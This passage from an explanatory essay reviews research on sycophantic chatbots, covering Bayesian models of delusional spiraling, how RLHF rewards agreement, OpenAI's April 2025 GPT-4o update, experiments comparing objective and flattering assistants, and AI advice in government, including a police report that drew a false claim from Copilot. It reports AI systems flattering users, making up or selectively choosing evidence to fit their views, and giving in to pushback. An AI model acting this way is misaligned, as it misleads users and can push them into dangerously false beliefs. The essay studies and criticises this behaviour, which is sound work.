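The sum runs over every possible rule h′. It is also the overall chance that the AI shows her d₁, since the AI draws examples from each rule as often as she states it. To find the average belief, one multiplies the formula by that chance and adds up the results for all possible examples. The sum cancels, which leaves:

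average p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

This second sum runs over all examples, whose probabilities under any one rule add up to 1. The calculation doesn't use the true rule, so the conversations can't bring people closer to it on average. As the conversations continue, about 60 of the 100 people will become certain of the first rule and 40 of the second, whichever rule is true. If the AI had drawn its examples from the true rule, and that rule was "any even numbers", 80 of the 100 would have ruled out the first rule after a single example.

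The result depends on people naming each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 had named the rule they thought more likely, they would all have seen a set going up in twos, and their average belief in the first rule would have risen from 60% to 88%. In that case, an AI that picks examples to fit people's guesses would strengthen a mistaken belief that was already common.

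### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

The same feedback may contribute to what journalists call "AI psychosis" or delusional spiraling, in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, including an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The paper uses a model to test whether this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

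In their model, a user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round, she states an opinion based on her current belief, and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

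Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so one report for the false view takes her from 50% to 60%. After 12 more reports for that view than against it, she is 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common with one that flattered the user in 10% of rounds. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of the users spiralled into the false belief and the other half became sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first.

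False information alone doesn't explain the spirals. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals, because its errors didn't build on the user's earlier ones.

#### A chatbot that can't lie

Restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduces spirals, but it can still push a mistaken user further in the wrong direction by choosing which of its two pieces of evidence to report. Both pieces favour the truth in 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6), and in those rounds the chatbot has to give her evidence against her mistake. In the other 64%, at least one piece favours her mistake, and a chatbot that always flatters will report it. An impartial chatbot would give her misleading evidence only 40% of the time.

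#### A user who has been warned

The other remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be flattering her. In this version of the model, she doesn't know how often it flatters, so she estimates that from the conversation while she updates her belief about vaccines. If the chatbot agrees with everything she says, she learns to ignore it and her belief stays near 50%. Spirals were much rarer among warned users. PPC Land, an advertising news site, points out that the scale on their chart stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for users who had no warning.

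When the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, spirals still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. An honest chatbot also agrees with people who are right, so a user who leans toward a false belief and hears repeated agreement has to allow for both flattery and the possibility that she is correct. Her confidence therefore still rises a little. When the chatbot flattered in more than 60% of rounds, the flattery became easier to detect and spirals declined.

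Combining the remedies didn't eliminate the problem either. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful sycophantic chatbot than to the lying one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of facts is harder to detect than made-up ones. The truthful chatbot sometimes has nothing agreeable to report, so it occasionally contradicts the user, which makes it look impartial.

#### How much the model says about people

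Some real people may resist a sycophantic chatbot better than the ideal user in Chandra and colleagues' model, whom they describe as an upper bound. She gives every report its full weight, whereas participants who guessed ages from photographs hardly moved when the AI agreed with them. Someone who underweights advice would spiral more slowly than an ideal user who hadn't been warned. The ideal user also has no other source of information, while most people could ask a doctor or a friend. And the model's chatbot never offers a point for the other side, unlike Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which did so when it brought people's choices closer together.

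The model shows that a spiral is possible without poor reasoning, but not how common spirals are, and its spiral rates depend on numbers the researchers chose. It also can't fully explain the real cases. The accountant and another man, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both men carried on.

### Confirmation without a motive

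None of these explanations requires anyone to want a particular answer. Wason's students had nothing to gain from a rule about twos, and the ideal user has no preference about vaccines. People who come away from a chatbot more convinced of what they already thought may have been using it to justify their view, or they may have treated its answer as evidence without realizing how much their question had shaped it.

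The wording of a question is therefore weaker evidence of legitimation than it first seems. If the pharmacist asks for reasons to leave the hospital, she may be collecting arguments to give her sister, or leaving may just be the option on her mind. A better test is to give her reasons for staying as well, unprompted. If she had missed those reasons only because her question was narrow, the fuller answer should change her mind about as much as it would for someone equally sure but with no preference. Leung and Urminsky's participants seem to have used the fuller answers, but they were reading about caffeine and ageing, and the researchers expect broader answers to have less effect on subjects where people resist changing their minds.

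## Making chatbots less inclined to agree

A chatbot could give the pharmacist the reasons for staying even if she doesn't ask. Whether it does depends partly on its training, and a common training method rewards answers that people like. Developers can change that reward, the chatbot's instructions, or how much information it has about the user.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people tend to prefer answers that match their views, the chatbot learns to agree.

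Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

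A modest bias in the ratings can still have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show with a standard model of this training:

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose a model originally goes along with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and that agreeing answers get one more point of reward. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time, even though the raters are no more biased. A model that originally agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7% with β at 2, so a model that is already reliable on a subject has some protection.

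Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch increased agreement with the wrong answer on those questions but reduced it on the rest.

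They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a one-point penalty would cancel the bias and keep agreement at 20%. They worked this out mathematically but didn't train a model with it. The method also requires knowing which beliefs are false, and nobody can say that the pharmacist is wrong to want a new job.

The researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do with thumbs-up buttons in chatbots, because they probably share any misconceptions in those questions.

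### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report how much each change contributed.

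The problem also got through OpenAI's checks. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Users' approval had helped to shape the model, so it was a poor test of whether the model had become too agreeable.

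OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back models that behave badly, even if users like them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities.

### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

In November 2026, Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The ordinary version had no special instructions. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, change its answer only for new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful. The mildly sycophantic version supported the user but could raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement before accuracy.

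The researchers first ran all four versions on standard tests. They then had 200 people each use one version to discuss three proposals: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the table, the first two columns of results come from the tests and the last two from the discussions.

| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after repeated pushback | Discussions in which opinion became stronger | Discussions in which confidence fell |
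|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 26% | 10% |

All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when users applied no pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in to pressure rather than its general knowledge.

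Participants rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not reliably differ, though with about fifty people per version, the study could have missed small differences. The result fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want more sycophancy than chatbots already provide.

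The objective version had little clear effect on what people thought. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they used. Confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the ordinary one, but this result became uncertain once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

Another 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from one version of the chatbot. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version and 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails.

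The researchers measured accuracy on questions the participants never saw, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it, since their instructions changed both. If people disliked the way it was expressed, developers could change that without giving up accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that approval had much the same effect in a warm reply as in a machine-like one, so warmth and agreement are at least partly separable.

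### An opposing view in the user's own terms

People may welcome disagreement more when it appeals to something they care about. In the study by Park and colleagues (also from November 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children.

For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because being present is how a parent shows care. The second agreed, but because it would leave her free for a bigger career opportunity later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her care for her children in the long run. Participants chose the first adviser in 31% of cases, the second in 29% and the third in 40%. No adviser opposed participants' decisions for reasons that ignored their values, so the study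 doesn't show how they would have felt about such advice.

A weakness of the study is that Park and colleagues inferred participants' "own" decisions from the questionnaire and never asked them what they would do. A mother who valued family most might still have wanted the promotion, in which case the third adviser was the one that agreed with her.

The preference also didn't carry over to other tasks. Participants next considered using the same advisers for tasks such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what they would recommend. Their choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the third adviser towards the first, and no adviser was a clear favourite. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them. People may be more open to an opposing view when they keep control of the decision,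 though the earlier preference may also have depended on seeing the advisers' replies.

### Three weeks with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot

The five studies by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, published in May 2026, compared a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, with an affirming one that supported users' views and a challenging one that questioned them. Making the chatbot neutral took a second request to the model, which removed any remaining validation from its replies.

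In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of these chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that uncritical support could do harm.

People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral or challenging chatbot, and were more willing to act on its advice. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). They were more certain of their views than people with the challenging chatbot, but no more certain than those with the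 neutral one.

This suggests that a chatbot can avoid some of the harm of affirmation without arguing with people, but that presenting several perspectives may not make them less sure of themselves. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This makes it more likely that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving AI, although those experiments measured different outcomes.

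Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found a preference for sycophantic AI. Of 500 people who had tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. If users could choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI planned, many would therefore probably choose an affirming one.

### Separating sycophancy from listening

A chatbot could avoid sycophancy by ignoring everything its users said, but it would then be a poor adviser. If the pharmacist thinks the company she wants to join will survive, her opinion is some evidence that it will. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish a reasonable response to such evidence from deference to the user.

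Researchers ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the question, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. For example, they might ask how likely a company is to survive for three years, given that it has just signed a large customer.

| Opinion in the question | Model's estimate | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
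| "Emma believes it will survive" | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| "I believe it will survive" | 95% | 19 to 1 |

Emma's opinion multiplies the odds by 1.7, which is the model's response to somebody's holding that view. Replacing Emma with the user multiplies them by a further 4.75. BASIL counts this extra shift as sycophancy and measures it in log-odds:

log(0.95 / 0.05) − log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.56

A second measure checks whether the estimate is consistent with the model's other answers. Suppose that, before any news of the customer, the model gives the company a 50% chance of surviving. It also estimates that 60% of companies that survive, and 20% of those that fail, would have signed such a customer. By Bayes' rule, its estimate after the news should be 75% (0.30 out of 0.40). Its answer of 70% was slightly too low, and the 95% it gave the user was far too high. But if deference had raised the estimate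 only to 75%, it would have cancelled out the first error, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped being sycophantic.

Atwell and colleagues tested six models on predicting how conversations would end and on judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. All six moved further towards the user's opinion than towards a third party's. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 in log-odds when the user gave an opinion and by 0.32 when a third party did, so a test without the third party would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. BASIL can also overstate sycophancy, because it assumes the user is no better informed than Emma. The pharmacist may have met the company's founders, and her opinion would then deserve more weight than Emma's.

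The same team retrained one small model to give estimates consistent with its own earlier answers. The retraining sharply reduced the extra weight it gave the user's opinion, but the team didn't test the retrained model on people and don't know whether users would be satisfied with it.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer, which was right in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. A developer who measures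 only agreement with users could miss this drop in agreement with trustworthy sources.

### Matching the remedy to the use

Removing flattery should help people who take praise as a sign that they are right, but experiments that varied the amount of flattery suggest that removing it isn't enough. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, one-sided facts affected attitudes, while validation alone did not. If a chatbot stopped complimenting the pharmacist but still listed mostly reasons to leave, she would get much the same picture as before.

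Giving both sides by default is better suited to people who would weigh the other side if they heard it. Researchers have also tested this on people, with Leung and Urminsky's broadened answers and with the neutral chatbot. The choices in Park and colleagues' study suggest a way to make people more receptive to the other side. For example, if the pharmacist wants to leave to learn new skills, the chatbot could point out what she might still learn at the hospital.

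Choosing evidence independently of the user's guess helps people who treat each new example as a test of their idea. This approach has the strongest experimental support for questions that have a right answer. In Batista and Griffiths' number task, about five times as many people found the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot. The pharmacist's decision has no such pool of examples. A developer could imitate one by removing her leaning from the question, having a model list the considerations, and then having the chatbot answer from that list. None of the experiments described here tested this on people.

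A chatbot could also answer first and ask for the user's view afterwards. It can't copy an opinion it hasn't received, so this should help anyone who wants an independent check. The pharmacist could write down her own view privately before reading the answer, so that she could more easily notice if she was simply following the AI. But her wording or the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may already reveal her leaning, and she can still push back after reading the answer. She may also know something the chatbot needs to answer well, so it should revise its answer if she provides that information.

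The experiments on agreeable chatbots have not tested this order on people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the opening message stated the participant's leaning, so a simple first test would be to remove that statement for some participants.

### Users who want a justification

A warning should help people who would discount a chatbot's agreement if they knew it agreed with everyone. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong.

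The banner made participants trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. It had no detectable effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though the experiment couldn't rule out a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in the first measure. Chandra and colleagues' ideal user would have given the chatbot's agreement less weight after such a warning, but these participants didn't clearly change their conclusions.

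That is what one would expect of people who wanted support. But everyone in the experiment used the same agreeable chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how much the chatbot had influenced them. Some may have felt they were in the right before they used it, in which case the banner had little influence to undo.

Someone set on justifying a decision can get around most of the other remedies. If the pharmacist dislikes a balanced answer, she can ask for a persuasive letter in favour of leaving, which is a legitimate request that a chatbot should be able to fulfil. She can also keep objecting, which may work, since the ordinary version in Naveed and Fain's tests ended with the right answer only 60% of the time under pressure. Or she can switch to another chatbot, and the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 shows how much that can matter.

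A less agreeable chatbot might still affect her somewhat. In Kunda's account, people who can't find enough support for a conclusion have to give it up, so making support harder to find could change some minds, but only if the alternatives were also less agreeable. A balanced answer would at least show her an objection, which she might find harder to dismiss if it appealed to her own reasons for leaving.

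The people the pharmacist wants to convince may have more influence than the chatbot's developer. If she expects her sister to read the whole conversation, she has a reason to ask a fairer question. Expecting to justify themselves made people more careful in the experiments Kunda described. Nobody in these chatbot experiments had to show anyone a transcript, so it is still unknown whether this would work with AI advice.

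## AI advice in government decisions

Public officials usually have to give reasons for their decisions to superiors, councils, courts or the press. Advice that supports a decision is therefore useful to them even if it arrives after they have decided.

Policy researchers noticed long before AI that officials use research to justify positions they already hold. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss described several ways governments use research. In the one most people imagine, an official has a problem, looks for the missing evidence and then decides. In what Weiss called the political model, officials have already taken a position, and each side uses the research that supports it. She didn't consider this improper as long as nobody distorted the findings and every side had access to them.

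In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Christina Boswell found that government bodies dealing with immigration used research to defend particular policies against critics, which she called substantiating, as well as to make decisions. They also used it to look like competent organisations that deserved their powers and budgets, which she called legitimising. Despite the names, substantiating matches legitimation in the pharmacist's case. Legitimising may apply to AI too, since an agency could buy a system mainly to look modern and objective.

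AI makes it much easier for officials to get advice that supports their position. A consultant takes months, may disagree with the client, and leaves behind a contract and a report. An official can get an answer from a chatbot in a minute, ask again if it doesn't support her position, and show colleagues only the version she likes.

Officials have to explain their decisions, so an official does no harm by asking a chatbot to help explain a sound one. But if she presents the chatbot's answer as the basis for her decision, councillors and judges will assume that a different answer would have changed it.

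### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) argue in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that an algorithm's apparent neutrality could also give a prejudiced official "a seemingly legitimate reason" to discriminate. They expected people to be more likely to follow advice that fitted their stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence, and expected this pattern to be stronger when the advice came from an algorithm. They tested both ideas in the Netherlands.

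Participants played school board members who had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had produced them. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose whether to follow the scores or the assessments.

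In the first experiment, few of the 605 citizens followed the score. They dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 11.5% of cases when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. About four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. This is evidence against automation bias, at least when the algorithm is unfamiliar and a written assessment contradicts its score.

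In the second experiment, half of the 904 citizens saw three teachers with typical Dutch surnames. For the other half, the lowest-scoring teacher was named El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. To test for selective adherence, they analysed only participants of Dutch descent. The table shows how often these participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

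| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 792 citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, 12.3% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch surname. This gap was smaller with algorithmic advice than with human advice, but the difference was not reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that algorithms make selective adherence worse, and it gives little reason to think they reduce it.

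Even the overall result is fragile. The difference is about 47 of 383 people versus 35 of 409, which is statistically significant at the usual threshold only with a one-sided test. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc justify that test on the grounds that they predicted the direction in advance.

The design also leaves open why the name mattered. The teacher called El Amrani always had the lowest score, so the experiment can't rule out that some participants were readier to dismiss her whatever her score was. A version in which she scored well would have been needed to show that they used the score selectively. If the score did matter, a prejudiced participant may have used it as an excuse, which would be legitimation, or may have sincerely found it more believable because of her name, which would also be unfair to her but would not be legitimation.

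The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often. They also followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% compared with 8.6% in the full sample). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the main reason was a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and staff then checked the applications it flagged. The authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those of foreign descent, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the civil servants took the survey in February.

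A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the shares who followed the algorithm (6.9%) and the consultants (8.8%) did not reliably differ. This fits the explanation, but nobody had surveyed the civil servants before the scandal. They may also have hidden their prejudices from a government-run survey panel, or been less prejudiced than the citizens to begin with.

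Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's study of court decisions in Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain defendants until trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score when the defendant was black than when a white defendant had a similar score. The evidence comes from real decisions, but the study compared court records, so the cases may have differed in ways other than race.

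### How politicians and officials read figures

Researchers have more often studied how people in government interpret evidence than how they use algorithms. The following experiments, which did not involve AI advice, tested whether politicians and officials read a simple set of figures correctly when the answer goes against their politics.

Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish local politicians to compare how satisfied parents were with two schools. Most answered correctly when the schools were called A and B, but when one was called public and the other private, they often misread the same figures in favour of the kind of school they preferred. Two of the researchers described the results in Good Authority.

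In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave politicians one, three or five pieces of information about rehabilitation after surgery, all favouring the same provider. The politicians' answers depended more on their prior attitudes when they had more information. The researchers had expected the opposite.

Christensen and Moynihan tested whether having to justify an answer would help. They showed 889 Danish city councillors how many people were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two elderly care providers. The satisfaction rates were 83% and 75%, which the councillors had to work out themselves. Some were told beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The researchers ran the same experiment on members of the public.

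The table shows the estimated chance of identifying the better provider when one was municipal and the other private. It compares people whose views on privatisation most strongly favoured the correct answer with those whose views most strongly opposed it.

| | Correct answer suits their views | Correct answer goes against their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
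| Politicians, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify their answers made politicians rely more on their prior attitudes. It seemed to make the public rely on theirs less, although that result was only marginally reliable. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answer spent about 29 seconds looking at the information, compared with 24 seconds for the others, so laziness doesn't explain the politicians' mistakes.

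Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to defend a position, because voters and allies punish them for changing their minds. The effect appeared among councillors who had been in office for at least five years, but not among the newly elected. Experienced councillors also tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them and to bring up other matters, such as staff training, when they didn't. The researchers hadn't designed the study to test their explanation, so it is only plausible.

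The wording of the task may have contributed. Participants had to say what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, which invited them to argue a case. They might have responded differently if asked to explain how they had reached their answer. Still, the result suggests that scrutiny does not always make people fairer. Scrutiny did make people more careful in the experiments Kunda described, but those participants had no reason to prefer one answer.

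Unelected officials may behave differently. *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information* (Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar task given to 438 Flemish government officials in Belgium. About nine in ten identified the better provider. The error rate was 10.8% when the private provider was better and 5.5% when the public one was, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the officials that politicians had a strong interest in their advice made no reliable difference either.

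There were so few mistakes that the experiment could easily have missed a small bias, and only 28% of the officials invited took part. Migchelbrink and colleagues also cite a study by Lerusse and Van de Walle that found officials and politicians about equally biased when choosing between local and non-local providers. Officials' training in neutral analysis may protect them from bias on clear numerical questions but not on questions of judgement.

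An AI could calculate the satisfaction rates in these experiments and state which provider's was higher, which would make the figures harder to misread. But an experienced councillor who disliked the answer could still change the subject to staff training, and she could use the same AI to write that argument.

### Judging and using AI tools

Governments also have to interpret evidence about AI itself, such as the results of a trial before they buy a system. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) tested how German citizens read such results, using samples of 1,692 and 2,464 people. In one version of the task, participants read that 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how human clerks had handled their parking permits. For an AI system, the figures were 202 and 41. The AI did better, with 83% satisfied compared with 78%,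 although the clerks had more satisfied users in total. Other participants saw the numbers reversed or attributed to "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

Attitudes to AI made no difference to accuracy with the neutral labels. With the real labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when that answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly went against it. The pattern was similar for questions about the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones didn't reliably make them more accurate. Wanting stricter regulation of AI had less consistent effects than liking or disliking the technology.

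Only 52% of answers to the parking question were correct, about what guessing would produce. Many participants may have skipped the calculation and answered according to what they already thought of AI. That would be a milder failing than working out the right answer and rejecting it, and publishing percentages instead of raw counts could be a simple remedy.

A good track record may not win over people who doubt an AI's accuracy, because they must first read it correctly, and the strongest doubters were the most likely to misread a favourable one. But Hemesath and Tepe studied citizens, and the Flemish officials made far fewer mistakes on a similar task.

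Interviews with officials who already work with algorithms are more reassuring. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline public staff about the tools they used to help make decisions. Staff most often combined a tool's output with their own judgement. Some avoided the tools, a form of algorithm aversion, and few simply deferred to them. How staff used a tool seemed to depend on whether they understood it, saw value in it and had a chance to modify it, and on what they thought of human judgement.

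Whether staff used the tool also depended on whether its results matched their expectations. They may have been right to ignore a tool whose results looked wrong, or they may have used it mainly when it supported what they already thought. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from interviews, because someone who cites a score only when it supports her decision may sincerely say that she combines the score with her own judgement.

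### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no tickets for visiting fans. A local safety advisory group had recommended withholding the tickets on 16 October, and West Midlands Police had told the group that this was their preferred option. The Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the force's advice. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the inspectorate's preliminary findings.

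According to Cooke, the force's first plans showed a genuine desire to accommodate the fans. It changed its position after speaking to Dutch police about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024 and reading official Dutch reports, so it was initially responding to evidence. But Cooke concluded that confirmation bias then influenced how the force reached its recommendation and how strongly it argued for it.

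In writing, the force overstated the Amsterdam disorder and the Maccabi fans' part in it. It told the group that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. It also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter.

Another error came from AI. In a report dated 24 October, the force wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable told inspectors and MPs that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the chief constable had blamed a Google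 search but later admitted to MPs that Copilot was the source.

Jacques (2026), in *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, goes further than the official findings by writing that the force used false intelligence from AI to justify the ban. The false match wasn't in the briefing that the group heard on 16 October. It appeared eight days later, in a report that the group's chair had requested after public criticism of the decision. Cooke writes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, but he doesn't date the Copilot search or conclude that its result affected their recommendation.

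The Home Secretary said the force "sought only the evidence to support their desired position" (quoted in Carey, 2026, *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Cooke's criticism was milder. He attributed the force's unbalanced communications to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion, and found no sign of antisemitism or malign intent. The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

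The report of 24 October came when the force was defending a recommendation that others had already acted on, which gives officials a strong reason to seek legitimation. But the report was also meant to inform a new decision, because the chair planned to reconsider the matter. Cooke doesn't give the question that someone typed into Copilot. A neutral question about Maccabi's last match in Britain could have produced the same false answer, and a past match isn't in itself a reason to ban anyone.

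The case is therefore better evidence that officials failed to check an AI's answer than that they used AI to support a decision. Some material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had properly validated it. The inspectors also struggled to establish what the Dutch police had said on 1 October, because nobody recorded the video meeting and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email.

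### Checking facts and limiting the AI's role

The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommended that chief constables introduce strong quality checks on intelligence prepared with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommended new guidance under which members of safety advisory groups would declare any use of AI and have a person verify the material. Such a check could have revealed in minutes that the West Ham match never happened, but checking each fact wouldn't reveal that a list of true facts was one-sided.

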